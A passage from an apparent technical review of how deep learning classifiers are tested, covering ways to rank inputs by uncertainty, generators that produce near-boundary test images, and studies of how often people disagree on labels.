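The main objection to the simple scores is that they rank confident errors near the bottom. If a classifier labels a pedestrian as a road sign with a confidence of 0.99, least confidence gives the image a score of 0.01, so people will label it only after almost everything else. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, point out that such errors can also do more harm than uncertain ones, because many applications act only on confident answers.

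The number of confident errors depends partly on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Many modern networks are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence suggests.

Even a calibrated classifier makes some errors with high confidence. If it answers 9,000 inputs with confidence 0.99 and 1,000 with confidence 0.70, it makes 90 errors in the first group and 300 in the second, so 23 per cent of its errors are confident. People who label the 1,000 least confident inputs find all 300 errors in that group, but the next 1,000 labels find only about ten more. If the classifier is overconfident and only 95 per cent of the answers marked 0.99 are right, the first group contains 450 errors, or 60 per cent of the total, and labelling the 1,000 least confident inputs finds only the other 40 per cent.

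Improving a classifier's calibration may not improve how it ranks inputs for labeling. A common method divides all of the classifier's scores by the same constant, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. With two classes, the inputs stay in the same order, so people would label the same ones first. With more classes, the order can change somewhat, but an input the classifier was far more confident about than the rest will usually stay near the bottom. To move confident errors up the ranking, a tester needs information that distinguishes them from equally confident correct answers.

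APFD gives a rough limit on how many errors are near the bottom of a ranking. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepGini had an APFD of 90.7 on clean encyclopedia entries, so the average error was about 9.3 per cent of the way down the list. At most 19 per cent of the errors could have been in the bottom half, because a larger share would have put the average further down. On small clean photographs the APFD was 77.2, which by the same reasoning limits the share to 46 per cent. The true shares could be much lower. These limits also do not show how confident the classifier was when it made the errors. The classifier of encyclopedia entries is right 99 per cent of the time, so its confidence may be close to 1 even for an input a tenth of the way down the list.

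### Recomputing the confidence

FAST, a method from Chen and colleagues, is designed to lower a network's confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. It is based on the observation that some features contribute almost nothing to confident, correct predictions of a class but can contribute a lot to confident, wrong ones.

The tester takes training examples of each class that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. They set one feature in a late layer of the network to zero, record how much the average confidence falls, and repeat this for every feature in that layer. For each class, they list the features that matter least, typically the lowest 5 per cent. For each new input, the tester notes the predicted class, sets the features on that class's list to zero and recomputes the probabilities, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. They then rank the inputs by applying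 DeepGini or another score to the new probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested FAST on eight image networks. On clean data, it raised the average APFD from 83.0 for DeepGini to 85.4 and was the best method for all eight. On corrupted data, it raised the average from 71.2 to 73.6 and was the best for seven. In a list of 10,000 images, a gain of 2.5 points means the average error comes about 250 places earlier. The improvement was larger near the top of the list, where FAST found about 14 per cent more errors than the simple scores. The APFD gain was smaller for text and audio, at around one point. These figures cover all errors, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from confident errors.

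The results have not held up well on other networks. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, FAST did worse than plain DeepGini in 14 of 18 cases, including all six clean datasets. On clean photographs from 100 classes, its APFD was 80.6 and DeepGini's was 86.9. Poorly matched settings are a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity with the method, because Jialuo Chen is an author of both studies. Li and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, and Chen and colleagues had found that FAST could fall below DeepGini if they removed too many features or chose too early a layer. A tester would need labelled data to find good settings for a new network.

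In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead run each input through 30 copies of the network saved at different points in training. For each copy, they add up how much its probabilities differ from the finished network's and halve the total. If a copy gives (0.6, 0.4) and the finished network gives (0.9, 0.1), the difference is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The final score combines the average difference with the finished network's margin, so an input comes early in the testing order if its probabilities varied a lot or if its top two classes are close.

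This can move a confident error earlier in the test order if the network was uncertain about the input earlier in training. It can't help when all 30 copies of the network confidently misclassify an input, because both parts of the score are then low. Liu and colleagues report that their method found errors earlier than competing methods did, with gains of 1.5 to 16.6 per cent on a measure similar to APFD. The method requires saved copies of the network, which an outside tester is unlikely to have.

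### Adding a score for unusual inputs

Li and colleagues propose DuFP, a method that combines two scores. The ambiguity score measures how close an input is to a rival class, and the atypicality score measures how unusual it is for the class that the network predicted. An input that is far from every rival class but unlike the training examples of its predicted class gets a low ambiguity score and a high atypicality score. A ranking based on ambiguity alone would put it near the bottom.

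Both scores come from distances between feature vectors. The tester takes each example's features from the layer just before the output and scales the vector to length 1. For each class, the tester then finds the distance r from the new input to the k-th nearest training example of that class, where k is a fixed fraction of the class's size. A short distance means the class has many training examples near the input. With d features, the class's estimated density there is proportional to 1/r^d.

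The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by the estimated probability of the predicted class. If the classes are equally large, it equals (r_pred / r_rival)^d. The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class, so it is proportional to r_pred^d. The tester takes the logarithm of each score and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the test set. The final score is usually 0.8 times the rescaled ambiguity score plus 0.2 times the rescaled atypicality score.

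A hypothetical test set of three inputs shows how the scores combine.

| Input | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival class | Ambiguity, rescaled | Atypicality, rescaled | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the boundary | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unusual | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The ordinary input and the unusual input are both five times as far from the rival class as from the predicted one, so ambiguity alone can't separate them. Adding atypicality ranks the unusual input above the ordinary one, but because atypicality has a low weight, the unusual input still ranks below the input near the boundary.

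Li and colleagues tested DuFP on clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of four image datasets and two text datasets. They compared it with 23 other methods, 22 of which were included in the comparison of complete rankings. DuFP had the highest APFD on 14 of the 18 dataset versions and the second highest on the other 4. The next table shows the APFD averaged over the six datasets.

| Version of the data | DeepGini | DuFP | Difference |
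| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 85.4 | 87.7 | 2.4 |
| Corrupted | 75.4 | 76.9 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 65.7 | 72.4 | 6.7 |

Much of DuFP's advantage comes from the three adversarial image sets on which DeepGini did no better than a random order. DuFP gained 6 to 16 points on those sets, but less than 3 points on the other adversarial sets and on most of the clean and corrupted ones. The improvement is consistent but modest on ordinary data, and a tester who uses DeepGini or margin gets most of the benefit with almost no effort.

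When Li and colleagues varied the weights, a mixture of the ambiguity and atypicality scores generally worked better than either alone, and ambiguity contributed more. This supports looking near the boundary first, as long as some of the budget goes to unusual inputs. The best weight depended on the data. For photographs from 100 classes, with few training examples per class, the weight on atypicality had to be 0.01 instead of 0.2, which gave that score almost no influence.

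DuFP also needs the training data and the network's internal features, which the supplier of a commercial system may not share. It took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to rank a test set, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the simple scores. It applies only to classifiers, because the two scores require a predicted class. All six datasets are standard research collections, and none comes from a system in which errors endanger people. Atypicality may matter more when the data in use differ from the training data, since many more inputs are then unusual.

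### Confident errors that look ordinary

Some confident errors occur on inputs that look typical. In the airport example, the small suitcase full of books looks like thousands of light suitcases, so its features will probably be close to those of the light suitcases in the training data and far from those of the heavy ones. Ambiguity and atypicality will then both be low, and the picture will be near the bottom of the list.

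A score computed from the classifier and its training data is unlikely to find such errors, because neither contains any sign that something is wrong. People who know something about the task may still find them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, call confident errors "unknown unknowns" and describe a game in which they paid people to find inputs that a classifier would get wrong, with higher payments for larger errors. The players found many more confident errors than conventional testing did. These errors also tended to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed completely, much as the single-threshold model missed every cold battery.

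The other option is to apply the random check described earlier to the bottom of the list, far from the boundary. This is slow when confident errors are rare. In the calibrated example with 90 errors among 9,000 confident answers, labelling 100 answers at random would find one error on average, with a 37 per cent chance of finding none. But it does not require anyone to guess what kind of mistake to look for.

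## How are new near-boundary cases generated?

Testers can only rank inputs that someone has already collected, and few of those may be close to a tie between two classes. Kang, Feldt and Yoo, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, report that one classifier's two highest probabilities differed by 0.996 on average across the test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A tester who wants to know how that classifier handles shapes between a 4 and a 9 will probably have to make them. Images near the boundary are easy to make, but it is harder to ensure that they are also valid inputs.

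### Bisection between two images

The simplest procedure is the halving search described earlier, run between two images that the classifier puts in different classes, say a 4 and a 9. The tester mixes them pixel by pixel, so that each pixel of the mixture has the value

(1 − t) × (value in the 4) + t × (value in the 9).

Halving the range of t 20 times locates a change of answer to within about a millionth of the distance between the two images. The tester needs only the classifier's answers. If the answer changes several times between the images, bisection finds only one of them.

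Most of the mixtures, however, are not valid inputs. If the upright stroke of the 4 is left of centre and that of the 9 is right of centre, the halfway mixture has two grey uprights and a faint loop, which no pen would produce. A person asked to turn a 4 gradually into a 9 would close the top of the 4 and keep a single black upright. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, traced such mixtures through a classifier's internal features and found that they passed through regions with few real images. A tie in one of those regions shows how the classifier treats images it will not receive in use.

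### An explicit model of the input

One method is to change a digit's shape and have a program redraw the pixels. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) does this with a tool called DeepJanus. The tool converts an image into an outline of smooth curves, each defined by a few control points. It then moves one of the points slightly and turns the outline back into pixels. The strokes stay smooth and solid, but after many moves they may no longer form a recognisable digit.

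DeepJanus searches for frontier pairs, which are two similar inputs, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. To make each starting pair, it takes an image that the classifier gets right and alters a copy. It then evolves a population of these pairs. In each generation, it alters one image in each selected pair at random and keeps the pairs that score best on two measures, called fitness functions.

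One of these pushes the pairs towards the boundary. For each image m, let lead(m) be the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The search tries to make

f₂ = lead(m₁) × lead(m₂), or −1 if the product is not positive,

as small as possible. If the original image has a lead of 0.85 and the altered copy 0.15, f₂ is about 0.13. If another alteration takes the copy's lead to −0.05, f₂ drops to −1 and the pair is on the frontier.

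The other fitness function, which the search tries to make as large as possible, is

f₁ = (distance to the nearest stored pair) − k × (distance between m₁ and m₂).

DeepJanus stores the frontier pairs it finds in an archive, and the first term rewards pairs that differ from those already there. In preliminary runs without this term, the search covered only a tiny part of the frontier. The second term keeps the two images in a pair similar. This matters because f₂ is −1 for any wrong answer, however confident the classifier was, so f₂ does not keep the misclassified image close to the boundary. The archive also helps, because when a new pair resembles a stored one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose images are more similar.

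Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits, which gives variety more weight than closeness. This may partly explain why Weißl and colleagues later found that DeepJanus's images were farther from a tie than those of their own tool, though they attribute the difference to DeepJanus's coarse method of moving points on an outline.

Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers of the same design to see what a frontier reveals about quality. One was right on 99.1 per cent of test images and the other on only 84.3 per cent, because they had trained it with a poor setting. People recruited online recognised the intended digit in 82 of 90 misclassified frontier images from the weaker classifier and 69 of 90 from the better one. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the digits they recognised was 1.52 for the weaker classifier and 0.46 for the better one.

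Riccio and Tonella expected a good classifier to fail only on images that people also find hard. The confidence ratings support this more than the error counts do. About three-quarters of the better classifier's frontier errors were on digits that were still readable, so a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy had many genuine errors close to its boundary. The exact share is uncertain because each image had only one assessor.

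Human judgements of how readable the frontier images were separated the two classifiers much more clearly than distance measurements did. The average distance from a clean reference digit to the misclassified images was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the weaker one, a small but statistically significant difference. When two people compared an image from each frontier and agreed on which was easier to read, they chose the weaker classifier's image 95 per cent of the time. Images from DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels directly, showed no significant difference in distance between the classifiers.

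### Where a simulated car leaves its lane

The same search works for driving if the control points define the shape of a road instead of a pen stroke. Riccio and Tonella tested a neural network that steers a simulated car using camera images. The network outputs a steering angle rather than a class, but each drive either passes or fails, so there is a boundary between the roads on which it passes and those on which it fails.

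DeepJanus scores each drive by half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, instead of by the lead of the correct class. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays by at most 1.5 metres gets 0.5, and one that strays by 2.3 metres gets −0.3. Whether a drive passes can therefore be computed from the simulation, without anyone labelling it.

People still have to decide which roads are valid. Riccio and Tonella used American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles an hour. They compared a network trained on a single wavy road with one trained on a set that included 30 more varied roads. The poorly trained network had 229 failing roads on its frontier, of which 56 met the guideline. The well trained one had 142, of which one met it, by less than five inches.

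For the well-trained network, the border between passing and failing lay almost entirely among roads that engineers should not build. A developer could use this result, which the digit study only partly showed, to separate failures that need fixing from failures that the design rules already exclude. However, the simulations varied only the shape of the road, always on flat asphalt on a clear day, so the frontier contains no information about low sun or a wet surface. Adding these conditions would mean searching more parameters, and drives are slow. One run with 12 pairs and 100 generations already needs about 1,200 new roads.

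DeepJanus also requires someone to have written a model of the input. Engineers who build cars and aircraft often have one, but there is no comparable set of control points for photographs of dogs.

### Searching with an autoencoder

A generative model learns from examples what the inputs look like, which removes the need to write a model by hand. SINVAD, the tool that Kang and colleagues built, uses a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks trained together. An encoder E turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder D turns a latent vector back into an image. Mixing two latent vectors and decoding the result,

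D((1 − t) × E(first image) + t × E(second image)),

usually gives something that still resembles a digit, because the decoder has learned to produce digits.

SINVAD adds random changes to the latent vector of a starting image, so its search isn't limited to the line between two images. It keeps only results that change the classifier's answer and gives priority to those whose latent vectors have moved least. This reduced the average gap between the two highest probabilities from 0.996 to 0.064 on MNIST and from 0.195 to 0.042 on small photographs from ImageNet.

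Kang and colleagues asked about 300 people per dataset how strongly each image resembled each of two classes. They compared SINVAD's images with the originals and with the output of two methods that add small amounts of noise. Of the four, SINVAD's image was the most evenly balanced between the two classes in 55 per cent of comparisons for digits and 58 per cent for letters, and people found it about as acceptable overall as a real image. This is good evidence that the search stays among realistic images. But an image that people find ambiguous is a poor test of whether the classifier is wrong, because the image may have no correct label.

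Such images can still show which classes a classifier has trouble separating. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some of the training labels of two digits that classifiers rarely confuse, then counted how often SINVAD could turn one digit into the other. With up to 10 per cent of labels mixed, the amount of mixing correlated more strongly with SINVAD's success rate (0.88) than with the ordinary test error (0.53).

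The decoder can also introduce errors. Kang and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet photographs with autoencoders, without any search. The classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4 to 59.5 per cent with an elaborate autoencoder and to 32.6 per cent with a simple one. Some changes in the classifier's answers on complex images may therefore come from lost detail, so a tester should compare each generated image with both the original and its reconstruction.

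### Mimicry: mixing layer by layer

Weißl and colleagues designed their tool, Mimicry, to keep more control over what changes. It uses a StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A StyleGAN represents each image as a stack of latent layers. In a common version, the first three layers mainly affect shape and perspective, the next four affect texture and finer structure, and the last ones affect colour. Mixing only the early layers of a car and a truck can change the vehicle's shape without changing its colour.

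Mimicry generates an image of the class to be tested and checks that the classifier agrees with the label. It then takes the class with the second-highest probability as its target and generates an image of that class. For a 5 whose runner-up is 6, it heads towards 6 and wastes no effort on 1 or 7. The mixture is

w′ = κ × w₀ + (1 − κ) × w_g,

where w₀ and w_g are the latent layers of the original and the target, and κ holds a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights. If another class becomes the runner-up during the search, the target can change.

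The search minimises two quantities. One measures how far the two classes are from a tie. With a single rival it is

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the original class and its rival. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.11, while 0.25 and 0.15 give 0.25. The gap is 0.10 in both cases, but the search prefers the mixture in which the two classes account for most of the total. The other quantity penalises sets of weights that resemble those already in the population. This encourages varied mixing recipes, which may or may not produce varied images.

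Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on five datasets: MNIST, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and ten classes from ImageNet. Each tool was limited to 15,000 predictions per case. Mimicry generally came closest to a tie, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST was not statistically significant. On ImageNet, it also stayed on the intended boundary more reliably than SINVAD: the original class was missing from the top two in 7 per cent of Mimicry's results and 59 per cent of SINVAD's.

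About 20 people per dataset then ticked every class they could recognise in a sample of ten images from each tool. The table gives the results for Mimicry. An image counts as valid if the assessor recognised at least one of the listed classes.

| Dataset | Valid | Original class recognised | Target class recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.460 | 0.422 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.944 | 0.417 | 0.280 |
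| House numbers | 0.865 | 0.240 | 0.325 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.470 | 0.089 |
| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.188 | 0.064 |

Validity falls steadily as the pictures become more complex. Label preservation, Weißl and colleagues' term for recognition of the original class, is also lower on ImageNet (0.188) than on MNIST (0.460), but it is highest on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, people saw the original digit and the target digit almost equally often, so the classifier's boundary was close to where people would put it. On ImageNet, they recognised some class in 71 per cent of cases but one of the two intended classes in at most 25 per cent, so in nearly half of all cases they saw only other classes. Assessors may have confused similar classes, since the ten included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray. With only ten images per dataset, a few unusual images could also have changed the figures considerably.

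For finding errors, recognition of the original class matters more than validity, because an image that has really become a 6 no longer tests whether the classifier recognises a 5. By that standard, DeepJanus did best on MNIST (0.690) and house numbers (0.328). SINVAD scored 0.243 on ImageNet, beating Mimicry, probably because it mostly blurs the original photograph and leaves the object visible. Mimicry's advantage is that it can reach a chosen part of the boundary with a recognisable picture, including for photographs that no one can model by hand.

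### Trading variety for realism

Generators have a setting called truncation that makes images more typical. It moves the latent layers w of an image towards the average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ × (w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the image is unchanged, and at ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60 per cent of its difference from the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested whether lowering ψ helps produce valid frontier pairs.

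They used bisection again, this time on the latent layers. They truncated each starting image, chose the classes with the next-highest confidence as rivals, and repeatedly halved the range of mixing weights until they found the smallest weight that changed the classifier's answer. They discarded pairs whose two images differed too much, and continued until they had 25 pairs for each setting. Two assessors judged whether each altered image was still a valid example of its original class. Each "yes" is therefore a confirmed classifier error, which is a stricter standard than the validity column in the previous table.

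An adaptive version lowers ψ step by step for a starting image that would otherwise fail the initial checks, so fewer starting images are wasted. The table shows how many of the 25 altered images the assessors accepted and, in brackets, how many starting images were tried.

| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 11 (504) | 20 (455) | 15 (161) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 (431) | 24 (392) | 22 (169) |
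| CIFAR-10 | 13 (275) | 17 (158) | 13 (255) |

On MNIST, fixed truncation almost doubled the number of valid errors, and the adaptive version needed less than a third as many starting images as no truncation. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version did not improve validity and barely improved efficiency. Fixed truncation raised the number of valid errors there from 13 to 17 out of 25, but this could easily be chance, particularly as its setting of 0.6 was one of several tried.

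On MNIST, Merabishvili and colleagues found that truncation made accepted images less varied. The average perceptual difference between them fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. The adaptive version had the highest average, 0.252.

They also tried lowering ψ alone, with no rival class and no mixing, until the classifier's prediction changed. For pictures of clothing, this was the most efficient method, producing 25 valid errors from 93 starting images. If a classifier's prediction changes as a shirt becomes more like the generator's average shirt, the classifier has a problem that a search aimed at rival classes might miss.

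### Changing one feature at a time

Mixing two images changes many things at once, so a tester who finds an error may not know what caused it. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weißl and Stocco (2026) instead use a tool called DETECT, which estimates which numbers in a StyleGAN's latent layers most influence the classifier's score and changes them one at a time. It then uses a vision-language model to judge whether each visible change is relevant to the task.

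DETECT changes individual features of an image, for example to test a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. Adding or removing the glasses should change the answer. In some images, the answer also changed when DETECT altered the eyebrows or the sunlight, which should not matter. An irrelevant change leaves the correct answer the same, so a changed answer is an error and nobody needs to label the new image. For relevant changes, DETECT continues in small steps until it reaches the boundary. It separates features imperfectly, and altering the glasses may also alter nearby shadows, so the tester still has to check that only the intended feature changed.

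### Contrast sets

People can create near-boundary text cases by editing existing examples by hand. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the experts who build a dataset make small edits to examples from its test set that usually change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For instance, an editor might reverse the verdict of the favourable film review "Slow to start, but gripping by the end" by changing it to "Gripping to start, but slow by the end".

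These edits cross the correct boundary, whereas DeepJanus, SINVAD and Mimicry search for the model's boundary. A contrast set can therefore expose a distinction that the model never learned. If a classifier judges reviews only by counting favourable words, the original and edited reviews get the same score. A search for near-tied scores would not single them out, but the edited review exposes the error. The cold batteries in the earlier example are the same kind of failure, though there the specification, rather than an editor, showed where the correct label changes.

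Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension, grammatical analysis and judging film reviews. Models did worse on the edited examples, by about 25 percentage points on the hardest datasets, even though the editors had not chosen the changes to defeat any particular model. Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. If a model is right on 90 per cent of originals and 80 per cent of edits, and each set has one edit, its consistency can be from 70 to 80 per cent.

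The tested models are several generations old, so the size of the drop can't be used as an estimate for current language models. Public contrast sets also become less useful over time, because later models may have been trained on them. A team testing a new system would do better to have experts write new edits of its own inputs.

### Access, cost, realism and variety

The table compares the main methods. The times are the averages Weißl and colleagues measured for 15,000 predictions, excluding the work of building an input model or training a generator.

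| Method | What it needs | Cost per case | Realism | Source of variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bisection of pixels | Two inputs and the classifier's answers | About 20 predictions | Poor | The choice of starting inputs |
| DeepJanus | A hand-built input model and class probabilities | 4 to 105 seconds | Good for simple shapes and roads | An archive that rewards new pairs |
| SINVAD | A trained autoencoder and the classifier's answers | 3 to 8 seconds | Good for digits, blurred for photographs | Starting images and random changes |
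| Mimicry | A trained StyleGAN and class probabilities | 77 to 413 seconds | Good for digits, weaker for photographs | Different mixing weights |
| Contrast sets | Experts and the classifier's answers | Expert time | High if the editors know the task | The editors' ideas |

None of the methods in the table requires access to the classifier's internal workings, so an outside tester can use them on a system that returns only answers or probabilities. Computing time is rarely the main expense. Mimicry takes about 80 seconds per image, so one machine could generate 1,000 images in less than a day. Paying several people to judge every image would probably cost more than the computing time. This favours methods that supply the correct answer with each case, such as simulated driving, edits of irrelevant features, and contrast sets.

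A generator's training data limits the variety of cases it can produce, whichever of these search methods testers use. Kang and colleagues note that an autoencoder reflects the gaps in its training data, so one trained on few faces from some ethnic group will rarely produce such faces. Testers often train the generator on the same data as the classifier, which gives both the same gaps. A generator trained on the records of warm batteries would almost never produce a cold one, however long the search ran, whereas an engineer with an input model can produce one by setting the temperature to 0.05.

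## What if people disagree about the right answer?

A generated image needs a correct label before it can be used as a test, and near the correct boundary people may not agree on one. Suppose a classifier's answer changes from 5 to 6 as the lower loop of a handwritten digit closes. The classifier has made an error if nearly everyone still reads the digit as a 5, but its answer is reasonable if half of them read it as a 6, because the image is ambiguous. The classifier's scores may be the same in both cases, so the tester has to ask people which digit they see.

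### Invalid, ambiguous and hard inputs

A near-tie between two classes can have several causes. The input may be invalid, like a grey smear given to a digit classifier, so that no class is right. It may be ambiguous, so that more than one class is defensible. Or it may be clear to people but hard for the model. A wrong answer is an undisputed failure only in this last case.

In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) give the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. An implant may confuse the program if few training images contain one, but an expert can label the image and developers can use it for retraining. Another image may contain too little information for anyone to decide whether it shows cancer, and then a probability is the most useful answer. If someone submits a picture that isn't an ultrasound, the program should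 refuse to answer and raise an alert.

Under one definition, an input is ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero. Taken literally, this includes a picture that one person in a thousand would label differently, so a tester needs a higher cut-off.

Ambiguous inputs often form a band along the correct boundary. Suppose road wetness is measured from 0 to 1, and people agree that a road is dry below 0.4 and wet above 0.6 but disagree in between. A classifier with its boundary at 0.7 makes undisputed errors between 0.6 and 0.7, and a search close to its boundary will find some of them. If retraining moves the boundary to 0.5, the same search finds only roads that people disagree about. Near-boundary tests can therefore become less informative as a classifier improves. Weiss and colleagues add that retraining on the undisputed errors should help a classifier, while retraining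 on ambiguous inputs may not.

In ordinary test data, most near-ties don't seem to come from ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 highest-entropy images out of 10,000 test digits and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and some were clear digits that the network was unsure about.

### How people label ordinary photographs

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues measured disagreement on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They paid 2,571 people to choose one of ten labels for each picture, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how the answers for each picture were spread across the ten labels.

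Most of the disagreement was over about 30 per cent of the pictures. That share would probably be smaller for sharper photographs, because Peterson and colleagues chose these small, blurry ones partly to get varied answers. Even 51 judgements leave some doubt about a single picture. If 70 per cent of them are "cat", the share of all similar people who would answer "cat" could plausibly be between 57 and 83 per cent.

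Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs in the usual way, with one label per picture, and none reproduced the spread of human answers well. The most accurate design was not among the three that came closest. Training on the human answers improved the match and made the networks much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. A tester therefore can't assume that an accurate network will be nearly tied between labels on the same pictures that people disagree about.

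### How often test generators produce unusable images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to label images that had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. The images came from five generators: DeepJanus, SINVAD, DLFuzz, DeepXplore (which changes the brightness or covers parts of an image) and Feature Perturbations (which alters the early layers of a generative network). The table gives the share of images that people considered valid and, of those, the share that still showed the original digit.

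| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Of the house-number images SINVAD generated, 90 per cent were valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original digit, so about 8 per cent of all the images were confirmed errors. A tester who counted every change in the classifier's answer as a failure would overstate the number of errors about twelvefold.

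These percentages leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed, which made up between 24 and 32 per cent of each tool's house numbers. Many ambiguous images were probably among them. Others may still be counted, because two assessors often agree by chance. If 70 per cent of people see a 5 and 30 per cent see a 6, two assessors give the same answer 58 per cent of the time. Five assessors would all agree only 17 per cent of the time, so a tester who collects five labels per image will notice most such cases.

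Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Each uses an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The validators accepted 84 per cent of the images and matched people's judgements 78 per cent of the time. But because people considered most of the images valid, a rule that accepted everything would have matched their judgements about 88 per cent of the time, by the study's counts. Neither validator rejected any of the 19 digit images that people had rejected. Both also accepted every ImageNet picture, including four from SINVAD in which people saw no real object. The validators check whether an image has the same low-level features as the training data, which is a poor test of whether it shows anything.

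Newer generators produce more usable images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generator using 364 assessors. For complex photographs, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produced up to 80 per cent more valid images that kept their original label. Simpler generators were good enough for digits. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets assessors answer "unsure" and reports the share of images that get this answer. It treats a high share as a possible sign of invalid images, but an assessor may also be unsure because two classes fit equally well. Offering "could be more than one class" and "nothing recognisable" as separate answers would separate these two cases.

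### Do images on a network's boundary divide people?

People who judged the images from DeepJanus and Mimicry often couldn't recognise the intended class, but those studies were not designed to measure how much people disagree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They used a diffusion model to generate images of digits that one network scored as a tie, or that two networks confidently assigned to different classes. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images.

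More than half of the images produced clear disagreement. For nearly 80 per cent of them, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues count an image as dividing people if each intended digit also gets at least 10 per cent of the answers. This threshold is easy to meet, because each image had only about six answers and one person's slip could be enough. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applied the approach to facial expressions. The entropy of people's answers was mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, where zero would mean full agreement.

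Images on a network's boundary often divide people, but the network's uncertainty may not show which ones. For one of the five networks that Wei and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the network's entropy and people's was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after they trained the network on people's answers. The first correlation may be low partly because they chose images that networks were uncertain about, which leaves less variation to correlate. Even so, testers need some human answers to find out where people disagree.

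### Do uncertainty scores detect ambiguity?

Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess, a tool that makes ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. For each pair of classes, it trains an autoencoder on only those two and forces their latent vectors into two separate clusters. Images decoded from the gap between the clusters tend to combine features of both classes. Another network, trained with the autoencoder, estimates the probability of each class, and AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

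They then tested 16 uncertainty scores on these images and on adversarial, corrupted and invalid ones. The table gives the results for digits, where the invalid images were pictures of clothing. Each number is the chance that a problem image gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
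| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DeepGini | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Surprise adequacy (distance version) | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Scores based on the output probabilities detected ambiguous images best, and scores designed to detect unusual inputs largely missed them. When DeepGini prioritises tests, it will therefore put ambiguous inputs near the top of the list, and labellers will spend time on cases with no single right answer. A tester can use the two types of score together. High entropy with low surprise suggests ambiguity, while high surprise suggests an altered or invalid image. The "ambiguity" score that Li and colleagues use in DuFP measures the model's confusion, so it doesn't establish whether people disagree about an input.

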